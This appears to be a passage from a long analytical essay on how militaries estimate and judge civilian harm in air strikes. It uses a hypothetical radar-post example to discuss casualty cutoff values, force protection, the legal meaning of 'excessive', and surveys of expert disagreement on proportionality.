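The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors or close to the explosion, and 0.25 for people in buildings that only the outer half of the hazard area reaches. Suppose half of a 4,000-square-foot house beside the radar post lies in the hazard area, close enough to the explosion for a factor of 1. If the house holds four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 2 × 4 × 1, or eight casualties. If it holds only one person per 1,000 square feet during the day, the estimate drops to two, and the analysts could recommend a daytime attack. The military counts the wounded as casualties too, so a night strike would match course B only if all eight people died.

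The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that an estimate of civilian casualties is never a precise "casualty count". The method leaves out people who happen to be driving or walking past, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. In March 2017, an American aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul, Iraq. According to Defense Daily, the bomb also set off explosives that the Islamic State group (ISIS) had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike had not known the civilians were inside.

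Better feedback might improve the estimates. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures and that the Pentagon does not compare its predictions with the number of people who actually die. The Pentagon replied that so many things affect civilian casualties that isolating the effect of one estimation tool is generally impractical. That may be true, but comparing predictions with actual deaths is simpler, and without that comparison nobody can tell whether strikes predicted to kill eight civilians usually kill four or sixteen.

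### Who may approve the attack

Under the 2015 rules, the casualty estimate determined who could approve an attack. Each operation had a casualty threshold in its rules of engagement, called the "non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value". If the estimate was above this value at every time of day, the commander had to send the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President for approval, unless they had delegated the decision.

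The threshold varied with the war and the target. Defense Daily gives a threshold of 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who helped run the air campaign against ISIS, recalled a threshold of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Officials described a similar sliding scale, based on the target's value and location, in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). By then the Pentagon had given the general in charge of the war more authority to approve riskier strikes himself, because targets could escape while he waited for a higher headquarters to answer.

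A strike could kill civilians even when the threshold was zero. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes one such strike at Hatra, Iraq, which military investigators judged to have violated the threshold. A higher commander did not necessarily review the decision, either. Gersten said that he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, to ask for a threshold of 15, and that Austin always told him to do what he thought best.

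The Pentagon removed the cutoff values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "effective or useful". Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, disagreed, saying that lower cutoffs had led to better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a cutoff of zero prolongs a war and gives a group like ISIS more time to commit atrocities. Both could be right, since a low cutoff might reduce the deaths from each strike but also lengthen the war. Determining which effect is larger would require reliable records of civilian deaths.

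The figures for Israeli forces in Gaza come mainly from journalists. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the army had allowed strikes in the first weeks of the war to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas fighter. The officers said it had sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a single senior commander. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and that earlier limits had usually been far lower.

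The Israeli army told journalists that it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when it expects excessive civilian harm. It acknowledged to *The New York Times* that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October, but said its forces had followed the law. The two newsrooms relied largely on unnamed officers, but both reported a figure of about 20.

The army's reply and the reported figures can both be true, because a threshold determines who may decide, not what is excessive. With a threshold of ten deaths at the radar post, the local commander can approve course B, with eight deaths, but has to refer course D, with twelve. If course B destroyed only the flag on the roof, eight deaths would plainly be excessive but still below the threshold. If the post were about to direct missiles at a crowded stadium, twelve deaths might not be excessive, but the commander would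 still have to refer course D. Engineers who build a preset limit into an autonomous weapon face the same problem.

A threshold also doesn't take alternatives into account, so it permits B even when a ground assault would kill fewer civilians. And because it applies to each strike separately, a commander could order twenty strikes with nine expected deaths each, 180 in all, without having to consult a superior.

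### American policy since 2025

After dropping the cutoff values, the Pentagon tried to protect civilians by other means. In 2022 it announced a programme to reduce civilian harm, and it opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support it. The programme put specialists in headquarters and on the teams that plan strikes. They could question an estimate or point out a school missing from an old map, and so catch errors that applying a cutoff would miss.

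The Pentagon has since cut most of this programme. In March 2025, Ismay and Khan reported in *The New York Times* that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth was moving to close the programme's main offices. By the end of that year the centre had nine staff, down from 40 in January, according to a report described by The Intercept (2026) in July. The Pentagon had also scrapped a database of civilian harm and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Eleven U.S. senators wrote to Hegseth in April 2026 that Central Command, which was fighting a war in Iran, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

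Current and former personnel told ProPublica in March 2026 that the Pentagon had also lowered the level at which officers may authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of people they may target. If so, officers lower in the chain of command now make decisions they once had to refer upward, with fewer specialists to advise them.

The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the cuts had left the United States unable to protect civilians adequately, The Intercept (2026) reported. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called even the inspector general's report a "whitewash". Democratic senators and humanitarian groups have asked whether the cuts contributed to a deadly strike on a school in Iran. The cuts came before the strike, but that does not show that they caused it, and Defense One (2026) also points to problems with the intelligence behind the strike.

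Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and in August 2026 it was still possible that the Pentagon would restore part of it. But in September the United States sent no delegation when a group it had helped to found met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in combat (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### How much risk soldiers should take

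Before a commander can choose between courses of action, somebody has to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable for the sake of force protection, which means keeping one's own soldiers from harm. McMahan recounts in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that the US government gave force protection almost absolute priority in NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo. A few years earlier, the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Somalia had damaged the US government politically. NATO therefore kept its pilots at high altitude, beyond the range of Serbian anti-aircraft fire, and its forces suffered no casualties.

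The philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin defend a limited priority for soldiers in *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005). They reason that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and in Israel often a conscript, and that a state owes its citizens protection and needs a compelling reason to endanger any of them. In their view, a state also has a special responsibility for people of any nationality in territory it effectively controls, because it can police that territory and arrest suspects. Where the state lacks control and terrorists operate among civilians, Kasher and Yadlin hold the terrorists responsible for much of the danger.

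They conclude that a state should put its own civilians and others under its control first, then its soldiers, and then civilians in territory it does not control. Kasher sums up the case with a question a soldier might ask: why should my state prefer an enemy citizen over me?

On this view, the choice between A and B depends on who controls the area around the radar post. If the enemy controls it, the commander may prefer the air strike, provided that eight civilian deaths are not excessive. If the commander's own state controls it, the civilians' lives take priority over the soldiers', and the ground assault is the better plan because it would kill seven fewer civilians.

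Critics can accept that a state has stronger duties to protect its own citizens and still reject this conclusion. A government does not wrong foreigners by spending its health budget at home, but it may not take a foreigner's kidney to save a citizen. The air strike is closer to taking the kidney, because the state's own bomb kills the eight civilians. Defenders of Kasher and Yadlin can answer that the state does not use those civilians as a means, and that the enemy put them in danger by placing a radar post beside their homes. That answer is weaker if the post was there before the homes, or if the civilians had no chance to leave.

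Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians of any nationality. They argue that war is a contest between combatants, who carry weapons and threaten one another. Civilians are not part of that contest, so soldiers who endanger them must try to reduce the danger, even if doing so is riskier for the soldiers. Margalit and Walzer's test is whether soldiers take as much care among enemy civilians as they would among their own civilians.

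Kasher and Yadlin said that soldiers could accept some burdens for the sake of civilians but need not put themselves in danger. In The New York Review of Books, Margalit and Walzer answered that the two are not so easily separated in battle. An army that warns civilians to leave has to find out whether they have left, and doing so will probably put soldiers in danger. Kasher and Yadlin (2016) returned to the disagreement in a reply to Walzer about how much risk soldiers must take.

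The test gives the commander a reason to prefer A, because few commanders would bomb a house with eight of their own citizens inside if soldiers could take the post on foot. But Margalit and Walzer do not ask soldiers to accept unlimited risk, and some people would say six expected deaths are too many to demand. The test also reflects any bias in how a state treats its own people. A government that feared public anger might sacrifice thirty soldiers to avoid killing one citizen, and it is hard to see why every army should have to do the same.

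The legal philosopher David Luban takes a third position. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, summarise it as the view that soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal value. They relate it to a risk-transfer ratio, which compares the risk a force places on civilians with the risk it removes from its own soldiers. Choosing B over A reduces expected deaths among soldiers by six and increases them among civilians by seven, a ratio of seven to six. If the lives are equal in value, the commander should order the assault, because B adds one expected death overall.

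But the margin is only one life, and the forecasts are much less exact than that. If the staff expected the assault to kill eight soldiers, the totals would be nine deaths for the assault and eight for the strike, so a simple count would favour the strike. Margalit and Walzer could still favour the assault, because they think soldiers have a duty to bear risk that civilians do not share. Valuing lives equally therefore does not give civilians priority without a further premise about what soldiers owe.

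One such premise concerns who benefits from the strike. If the eight civilians live in the town under rocket fire, destroying the post would make them safer too, so a defender of the strike could argue that they should share some of the risk. If they live beside the post and the rockets never threaten them, they would die for other people's safety. The table in the first section does not show which is true, so a staff that wants to use this argument has to find out where the civilians live and whom the rockets threaten.

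### Soldiers' safety as a military advantage

In a narrower version of this dispute, lawyers disagree about whether the safety of the attacking soldiers is part of the military advantage that the proportionality rule weighs against civilian harm. In *The Principle of Proportionality: "Force Protection" as a Military Advantage* (2012), Robin Geiss accepted that soldiers' safety can count, but not that it automatically outweighs harm to civilians.

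The practical argument for counting soldiers' safety as part of an attack's military advantage is that soldiers who survive can fight again, and a force that loses too many may have to abandon its campaign. The argument against is that an attack is supposed to gain something against the enemy, such as destroying a radar post, while the attackers' survival is only a reason to prefer one method of attack. On this second view, soldiers' safety belongs under the duty to take precautions, where it helps determine whether a less harmful method is feasible.

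At the radar post, the broad view counts both destroying the post and keeping six soldiers fit to fight as advantages of the air strike, while the narrow view counts only destroying the post. But the strike saves the six soldiers only when compared with a ground assault, not with holding back. A lawyer who counts them as an advantage has therefore assumed that the force would otherwise attack on foot. The more dangerous that alternative looks, the more civilian deaths the strike could seem to justify, so a commander could make almost any strike look better by comparing it with a reckless assault that nobody intended to order.

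### Ordering soldiers to their likely deaths

Military ethics has to explain why a commander may send soldiers to die. The traditional view, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) describes it, requires soldiers always to put the mission and the safety of noncombatants before their own lives. The essay objects that this treats soldiers' lives as having no value apart from their military use. If that were right, a commander would have less reason to protect a soldier on the last day of service than a new recruit. Hardly any officer believes this, so a justification for sending soldiers to die has to allow that their lives matter for their own sake.

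Consent partly explains why militaries weigh soldiers' lives differently from civilians'. Volunteers know they may have to fight, and they accept pay, training and authority on that understanding. But they agree to a career, not to a particular assault, and they cannot resign when the order comes. Deploying to Iraq or Afghanistan increased American troops' risk of death by about 45 in 100,000 on average. In an assault that kills six of 120 soldiers, the risk is 5,000 in 100,000, more than a hundred times as high. Someone who accepted the smaller risk has not clearly accepted the larger one, and conscripts may not have accepted either.

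Soldiers have reason to accept risk because of their role, as well as their consent. People stay out of burning buildings because they rely on firefighters to go in. Soldiers have a similar duty, and their weapons and training give them a better chance of survival than an untrained person would have. They also have legal permission to kill enemy combatants, which civilians do not. It would be unfair for them to use that permission and pass all the resulting danger on to people who lack it.

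Neither consent nor role justifies a pointless death. A firefighter has no duty to enter an empty building that is about to collapse, and a soldier's oath does not make it right to sacrifice six lives for a flag. The mission has to protect something important enough to justify the deaths, which at the radar post mainly means the people in the town. If all lives count equally and nothing else is at stake, the assault is better than holding back only if it prevents more than seven deaths. If an intelligence officer tells the commander to expect the rockets to kill two more people before the enemy withdraws, the commander has a strong reason to wait.

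The lives a mission protects do not by themselves justify risking soldiers' lives either. If they did, a commander short of troops could force six passers-by to join the assault, since their deaths would save just as many people in the town. The soldiers differ from the passers-by in their role and, if they volunteered, their consent. These reasons are weaker for conscripts, which may be why Kasher and Yadlin, who write about a conscript army, demand so much before a state puts its soldiers at risk.

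A commander who gives a justified order still has duties to the soldiers who carry it out. The commander should make sure they know how dangerous the assault is and should not give the worst tasks to the same platoon every time. If better smoke cover would save one of the six and another unit could spare it, the commander has to ask for it, because a soldier's agreement to risk death for the town does not cover a death that a request could have prevented.

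## When civilian harm counts as excessive

Whether the eight civilian deaths expected from the air strike would make it unlawful depends on the proportionality rule, especially the word "excessive", and not on a fixed casualty threshold. Lawyers can say fairly exactly what the rule compares. But when researchers asked experts how many civilian deaths a given target could justify, their answers differed by hundreds.

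### What the rule compares

States first wrote the rule into a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under the Protocol, the expected harm to civilians must not be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Gillard (2018) points out in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* that the rule appears three times in the Protocol. Article 51 lists disproportionate attacks as an example of indiscriminate attacks. Article 57 forbids planners to launch such an attack, and requires those carrying one out to cancel or suspend it if the disproportion becomes apparent. A pilot who arrives over the radar post and sees a wedding party next door must therefore reassess whether the expected harm is excessive, even if headquarters decided that morning that it was not.

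The rule binds the United States even though it has never ratified the Protocol. In their 2005 study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude that state practice has made the rule binding in civil wars as well as wars between states.

The rule covers injuries to civilians and damage to their property as well as deaths. Gillard counts disease as an injury and sees no reason in principle to leave out mental harm, though it is hard to identify and measure. Damage to civilian objects includes damage to the natural environment. In each case, the attack must cause the harm and the attacker must be able to foresee it. If the air strike would also wound twenty people and cut off the water supply to a clinic, a staff that counts only the eight deaths understates the harm.

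Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* describes a 2016 meeting in Quebec where about 20 legal and military experts discussed how to weigh civilian harm. Nearly all of them held that every civilian life counts the same, whatever the person's age or loyalties. One suggested that medical staff might count for more because they save others, but most doubted it. Objects count according to their use to civilians, so a school outweighs a shop, and a block that houses six families outweighs the same block with two. The experts also put life above property and expected any commander to destroy 30 shops if that would spare ten people. They disagreed about whether property damage could ever outweigh a single life. These judgments rank harms without establishing how much of one kind equals a given amount of another.

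The advantage has to be concrete and direct. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, it must be substantial and fairly close, and planners should disregard gains that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. US policy lets planners count gains that come from related actions or arise later. Jason Wright, a former US Army lawyer who advised a headquarters in Iraq, thinks this departs from the accepted rule. *'Excessive' ambiguity* (Wright, 2012) sets out both positions. At the radar post, planners can count stopping the rockets' guidance this week, but not a hope that the enemy will lose heart in a few years.

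The value of the advantage depends on facts that the table of plans omits. Destroying the post gains little if the enemy has a spare radar ready, and a great deal if it has none. The experts in Quebec likewise judged the value of killing an enemy leader by its effect on future operations, including how easily the enemy could replace the leader. They gave no weight to the leader's past actions.

One of the experts thought that commanders no longer have to compare unlike things when an attack would stop an unlawful attack on civilians, because civilian lives are then on both sides of the comparison. The radar post may be such a case. If the air strike kills eight civilians and prevents thirty deaths in the town, a commander can at least compare deaths with deaths. But the commander still has to decide whether killing people counts the same as failing to save them, and how much to trust a forecast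 of what the enemy would do without the strike.

### Judging by what the commander knew

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged on what the commander should have foreseen beforehand, because commanders can act only on forecasts and the result depends partly on luck. A strike that a commander should have expected to kill forty people for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if everyone happens to be out. If the commander reasonably expected eight deaths, the presence of forty people in a cellar that nobody could have detected does not make a lawful strike unlawful.

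Not knowing that an attack would harm civilians is an excuse only if the ignorance was reasonable. In the 2003 Galić case, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected. A commander who ignores a report of children in the target house fails that test.

Some lawyers would weigh the likelihood of each forecast result as well as its size. The tribunal dealt with uncertain results in the Gotovina case, when it considered the shelling of an apartment belonging to Milan Martić, a Serb leader in Croatia. The trial judges thought the shells had little chance of hitting Martić but could disrupt his ability to move and command. They also saw a significant risk of many civilian casualties and ruled that risk excessive. According to Gisel, the appeals judges faulted this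 reasoning because the trial judges had made no concrete assessment of the military advantage and no findings on the resulting damage or casualties. Nobody could check the ruling without some account of how much each side of the comparison mattered.

Past results still matter as evidence for the next forecast. One expert in Quebec argued that commanders should change their expectations when assessments after attacks repeatedly differ from planners' predictions. An army therefore has both a legal and a practical reason to compare its forecasts with the actual deaths.

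### "Excessive" and "clearly excessive"

Eight deaths can't be greater or less than the loss of a radar post, because no single scale measures both. Civilian harm is excessive when the particular military gain can't justify it. A very large gain might justify many deaths, but even one death is excessive if the attack would achieve almost nothing.

The rule also sets a limit for each attack rather than a way to choose the best one. The air strike could pass the test even though a less harmful plan is available, an issue covered by the duty to take precautions. The strike could also be excessive even if it is the least harmful way to destroy the post.

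States adopted the word "excessive" with little discussion. One expert in Quebec reported that the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven suggested it at the treaty conference, when delegates were looking for an alternative to "proportionate". Some lawyers think the word favours the attacker, since it permits any harm short of excess. Others answer that the rule exists to protect civilians and that commanders should read it that way.

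Before deploying to Iraq in 2007, Wright asked a panel of three specialists whether there was a consensus on what "excessive" meant. Their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was merely unreasonable. Wright later reviewed the commentaries and court decisions and concluded that nobody can define the word. Gillard is more hopeful and calls the standard wide but not indeterminate.

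The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a narrower test for convicting a person of a war crime.

| | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a breach | Mainly the state or armed group | An individual |
| What the attacker foresees | Harm that the attack may be expected to cause | Harm that the attacker knows it will cause |
| Degree of harm | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
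| Military advantage | Concrete and direct | Concrete and direct, taken overall |

An attack can therefore break the rule without being a crime. If the eight deaths at the radar post were excessive but not clearly so, the state would have acted unlawfully, but the ICC could not convict the commander of this offence. The experts in Quebec agreed that nobody should interpret the Protocol as if it contained the word "clearly", because that would give civilians less protection than states had promised.

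ICC prosecutors applied the narrower test to Israel's boarding of a vessel bound for Gaza, in which ten civilians died. They reasoned that Israeli forces probably saw the seizure as essential to their blockade and expected low-level violence with some civilian casualties, but not ten deaths. They therefore did not consider the boarding disproportionate.

### The reasonable commander

The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia tried to say who should make this judgment. In its report, the ICTY committee listed four questions that remain even after everyone accepts the rule:

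- What relative values should one give to military advantage and to harm to civilians?
- What should one include in each total?
- Over what period and area should one measure them?
- How much danger must a commander accept for the attacking force in order to limit harm to civilians?

The committee thought people might have to answer these questions case by case, and that the answers could vary with a decision-maker's values, training and combat experience. It proposed the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard. It expected such commanders to disagree sometimes in close cases, but to agree in many others that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

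The period and area over which harm is assessed make a practical difference. The tribunal's earlier judgment in Kupreškić suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area of the law might be unlawful when taken together. The committee disagreed, holding that lawful attacks do not amount to a crime merely because there are many of them.

One of the committee's hardest cases was the attack at Grdelica Gorge on 12 April 1999, when a NATO aircraft hit a passenger train on a railway bridge and then attacked the bridge again. The committee recommended no investigation, though its members disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless. Amnesty International took a harsher view in *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, "Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?*, inferring from NATO's explanation that the pilot had understood the mission as destroying the bridge regardless of the harm to civilians.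 If so, the pilot never weighed that harm, which no reasonable commander could defend.

Some lawyers object to making a soldier the judge. Michael Bothe found the standard unsatisfactory unless one defines the commander "in more civilian terms". An officer trained for years to win battles may give victory more weight than the people living near the target would. Several experts in Quebec defended the standard, arguing that only someone with military training can tell what an attack would gain. That is a good reason to ask officers what the radar post is worth to the enemy, but a weaker reason to let them alone decide how many civilian deaths destroying it would justify.

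If the standard followed each army's own habits, the law would be strictest for the armies that take the most care, and an army that had always disregarded civilians could lawfully continue to do so. Some of the experts therefore wanted a single standard for everyone. Several also held that a state remains responsible if it gives an inexperienced officer a decision beyond that officer's competence.

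In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Aharon Barak, the outgoing president of Israel's Supreme Court, described the rule as a value-based test because it balances conflicting values and interests. The court gave the example of a sniper who fires at soldiers or civilians from a porch. Shooting back is proportionate even if it harms a civilian, but bombing the building from the air and harming scores of residents and passers-by is not.

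*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) explains that Barak required more than this balancing. The attack must also be a rational way to achieve its goal, and there must be no less harmful way to achieve it. These two tests depend mostly on facts, so people can often settle them without deciding what a life is worth.

### The cases in the middle

Critics of the rule say nobody can balance two things as different as civilian deaths and military advantage. On this view, a commander who says eight deaths are "not excessive" is presenting a feeling as a measurement.

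Defenders can reply, as Chang does with her extreme cases, that people judge clear cases without any unit of measurement. Military manuals contain many such cases, and Gisel collects several. It would be excessive to bombard a village because of a single sniper, but not to bomb an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the field beside it. Some of the manuals' examples are weaker evidence. Bombing a camp because the refugees there knit socks for soldiers would be an attack on civilians, which the principle of distinction forbids before any weighing begins.

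Clear cases help only a little with harder ones. Suppose everyone agrees that two civilian deaths would not be excessive for the radar post and that forty would be. Then one death would not be excessive, and fifty would be. But these judgments don't settle whether eight would be excessive. More examples could narrow the gap between two and forty, but only as long as people agree about them.

The experts in Quebec had the same trouble with a hypothetical case of their own, an attack that would kill the leader of the Islamic State group and two junior commanders, along with about 15 civilians. It would also destroy a house and damage a school. The expert who presented the case thought it had no clear answer. Most of the group believed the law could still work while leaving commanders some room for judgment, since trained officers share a sense of the outer limit.

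Some armed forces use a matrix to identify the clear cases. The staff grades the expected harm and the military advantage as low, medium or high, and an attack with high harm and low advantage is immediately classed as excessive. Other combinations may go to a higher commander. This can improve the decision even though, as some of the experts complained, it does not supply the missing criterion for excessive harm. A senior officer usually has more information and more advisers, and is less likely to approve a bad attack merely because the staff has spent weeks tracking the target.

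Under the ICRC's commentary, the interests of civilians should prevail when there is reason to hesitate. Commanders can apply this rule without a common unit for civilian harm and military advantage. If a commander cannot tell whether eight civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a radar post, the air strike should not go ahead. But the rule does not restrain a commander who has no doubts, and two commanders can be equally certain of opposite answers.

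Outsiders may be surprised by how certain an official can be that civilian harm is not excessive. In 2009, an American jet bombed two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan at the request of German forces. Up to 142 people died, most of them civilians, according to *How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019). Germany's federal prosecutor found that the officers who called in the strike had not known the civilians were there, and that even dozens of expected civilian deaths would not have been out of proportion to destroying the tankers and killing senior Taliban.

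### How far experts agree

If reasonable commanders usually agree, the lack of a unit may do little harm. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether they do. They surveyed 289 academic experts on the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens with no special expertise. Since no one knows the correct answers, the researchers looked at whether the answers were reliable. They applied three tests:

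- Convergence: do people give similar answers about the same attack?
- Sensitivity: do they allow more harm when the target matters more?
- Robustness: do they ignore details that should make no difference?

Each person read about an attack on the enemy's main headquarters and another on a fairly small airbase. Those who accepted the target as legitimate could allow the attack only if it put no lives at risk, allow it for almost any number of deaths, or name the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept. They could also decline to give a reasoned answer. To test whether the answers were robust, the researchers changed the order of the two targets, first showed some people a number that might influence them, and described the attack as either past or future.

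The experts understood the rule in general. Citizens spread their choices fairly evenly across the three substantive answers, while academics and officers were less likely to choose either extreme. Academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, while citizens hardly distinguished between the two. Academics' answers were no more robust than citizens', but officers showed no significant bias.

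Neither group of experts agreed among themselves. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019) reports that the median academic would accept 125 civilian deaths in an attack on the headquarters, with a gap of 450 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Among officers, the median was 50 and the gap was 183. At least half the officers who named a number would therefore reject an attack on the headquarters that they expected to kill 150 civilians, while at least a quarter would allow it. The gap was smaller among officers than among academics, but in both groups it was more than three and a half times the median.

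American academics and officers accepted more deaths than those from other countries and disagreed more among themselves. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, explains that they had hoped experts would help them find the number that converts military value into permitted deaths, but the experts could not provide it.

A few sentences about an imaginary headquarters give little detail, so people may have differed partly because they pictured different wars. In Just Security, critics of a separate survey of lay people argued more broadly that such surveys encourage people to judge attacks by their effects, when the legal test is whether the commander's judgment was reasonable at the time. The survey's author replied there, defending the decision to ask lay people but conceding that real judgments often depend on context.

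These criticisms apply only partly to the study by De Wijze and colleagues, which questioned officers as well as lay people and asked them to set a limit on casualties rather than judge known ones. More context does not guarantee agreement. Expert witnesses in the Gotovina trial assessed a real case differently, and some of the experts in Quebec had seen different armed forces give radically different answers to the same scenario.

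An earlier experiment helps show what experts disagree about. In 2013, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked 331 Israeli legal experts whether a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza was proportionate. Each expert received one of 16 versions of the plan at random. The versions combined four goals with four levels of risk to people's rights.

Moving the target's car out of an urban area made the experts about 24 percentage points more likely to call the plan proportionate. Changing the goal from punishment to prevention made them 20 points more likely to do so. Surprisingly, saying that the attack the plan would prevent was likely to be severe made no measurable difference, though the wording or the sample size may explain that.

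Judgments also varied with political views. Hawks had a 91 per cent chance of calling a plan proportionate, compared with 78 per cent for centrists and 52 per cent for doves. The researchers could not assign political views at random, so the correlation does not prove that politics caused the difference. But they found no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to the facts. Each group seems to have started from a different position and adjusted it in much the same way. Requiring a plan to pass the additional tests in Barak's judgment led to fewer approvals but did not reduce the gap between the political groups.

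The researchers suggest that this shared response to the facts makes the lack of a common unit a less serious problem in practice than critics expect. That is true for comparing strikes, but not for setting a limit. Hawks and doves can agree that a strike with twelve expected deaths is harder to justify than one with eight, because that only requires ranking the two. They can still disagree about whether eight is already too many, which a ranking cannot settle.

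In another experiment, reported in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, Broude and Levy (2019) tested whether people can judge an attack without being swayed by its result. They gave people the same facts about a commander's decision but told some that civilians had died and others that none had. One of the three scenarios drew on the Kunduz strike. Under the law, the result should make no difference, yet in every group people tended to call the attack unlawful when civilians had died and lawful when they had not.

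Experience reduced the bias. Furze reports that Israeli students who had served in combat showed the least, and that Australian officers also did comparatively well. Still, there are reasons not to leave investigations to combat veterans alone. Levy warns that experienced people can be overconfident, and they may also sympathise with the officer under investigation. One remedy that doesn't require veterans would be for investigators to judge the decision from the commander's file before learning how many people died.

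### Judging the procedure or the person

If experts cannot agree on a number, investigators could examine how the commander reached the decision. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, proposes that armies and their critics focus on the process before an attack and on how the force investigates civilian harm afterwards. Without deciding how many lives the radar post was worth, an investigator could ask whether the staff found out who lived nearby, considered a smaller bomb or a daytime attack, and recorded the expected advantage before the commander gave the order.

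One expert in Quebec compared this approach with a fair trial, in which the law makes judges follow a procedure even though most people think they are reasonable. Another expert warned that commanders may complete every item on a checklist without considering the attack as a whole. The order of the steps can matter too. The experts understood that American forces assess proportionality last, after taking precautions, while some European forces assess it early and then repeat the assessment. Some feared that assessing it last might lead officers to call an attack proportionate merely because they had taken every precaution.

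The main weakness of judging only the procedure is that a diligent staff could verify every address, choose the smallest suitable bomb, and still approve 500 civilian deaths for one radar post. Procedure has to be combined with some limit on the result, even if people can agree on that limit only in extreme cases.

Records would also help show where armies draw the line. Technologically advanced forces usually document their targeting decisions, and some of the experts wanted states to publish these records after a war ends. Others objected that future enemies could exploit them, for instance by placing a target among just enough civilians to prevent an attack. Despite that risk, states could show the records privately to a court or an independent reviewer.

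De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give commanders practical guidance. They suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics instead, which starts from a person's character. A commander with the right character would take the eight deaths seriously, look hard for a way to avoid them, and refuse to order the strike out of anger or ambition. Two such commanders might decide differently about the radar post without either acting badly.

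But good people can make terrible decisions, and the civilians who live beside the post need protection from those too. Investigators also have to infer a commander's character from what the commander did. If someone bombs a crowded house to destroy a flag, we may conclude they lack compassion, but only because we have already judged the deaths excessive.

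## Calling a choice right or wrong without a common scale

A commander who has no exchange rate between soldiers, civilians and missions can still reject course D, because B achieves the same result with fewer deaths. That comparison doesn't settle the choice among A, B and C. For such choices, philosophers have suggested forbidding certain acts outright, asking what justification the commander could offer each person at risk, and relying on good judgment. Another method is to vary the weights given to soldiers, civilians and missions within reasonable limits and see which verdicts stay the same.

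### Dominated plans

B dominates D, meaning it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. No individual has grounds to prefer D either, because D's larger bomb has a blast that covers all of B's, and the eight people who die under B would also die under D.

Dominance settles few choices, however, because an option that is better in even one trivial respect is not dominated. If the larger bomb is already on the aircraft and the smaller one takes ten minutes to load, D is better than B in one respect, so B no longer dominates it. Hardly anyone would accept four more deaths to save ten minutes, but that judgment requires weighing deaths against minutes, which dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

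A staff can sometimes find a plan that dominates the others by describing its options in greater detail. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. If they consider only splitting it or fighting over it, one person's gain is the other's loss. But they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have what they value most. "Air strike" likewise covers strikes at different hours. Suppose the house beside the radar post holds eight people at night but one at midday on market day. A strike at that time would kill one civilian and no soldiers, so it dominates both A and B.

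London and Mohseni prove that if the decision-maker cannot rule out in advance that such a plan exists, a closer look has some chance of revealing it. They add that if each further search has the same drawbacks and tends to yield less, the decision-maker should stop once the drawbacks outweigh the expected gain. A commander whose town is under rocket fire may reach that point quickly. Even the midday strike does not dominate C, because nobody dies in the operation if the force holds back.

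### Constraints and intended harm

A constraint, such as the rule against attacking civilians, excludes a plan whatever its benefits, so a commander can apply it without weights. Bombing the homes of the radar crew's families to make the crew desert would be wrong even if it saved more lives than it took. But A and B also kill civilians, and a constraint against every act that foreseeably kills a civilian would rule out both, along with almost any war.

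The doctrine of double effect offers a narrower constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they aim only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. Joseph Mangan's 1949 version permits an act with one good and one bad effect if it meets four conditions:

- The act is good, or at least neutral, in itself.
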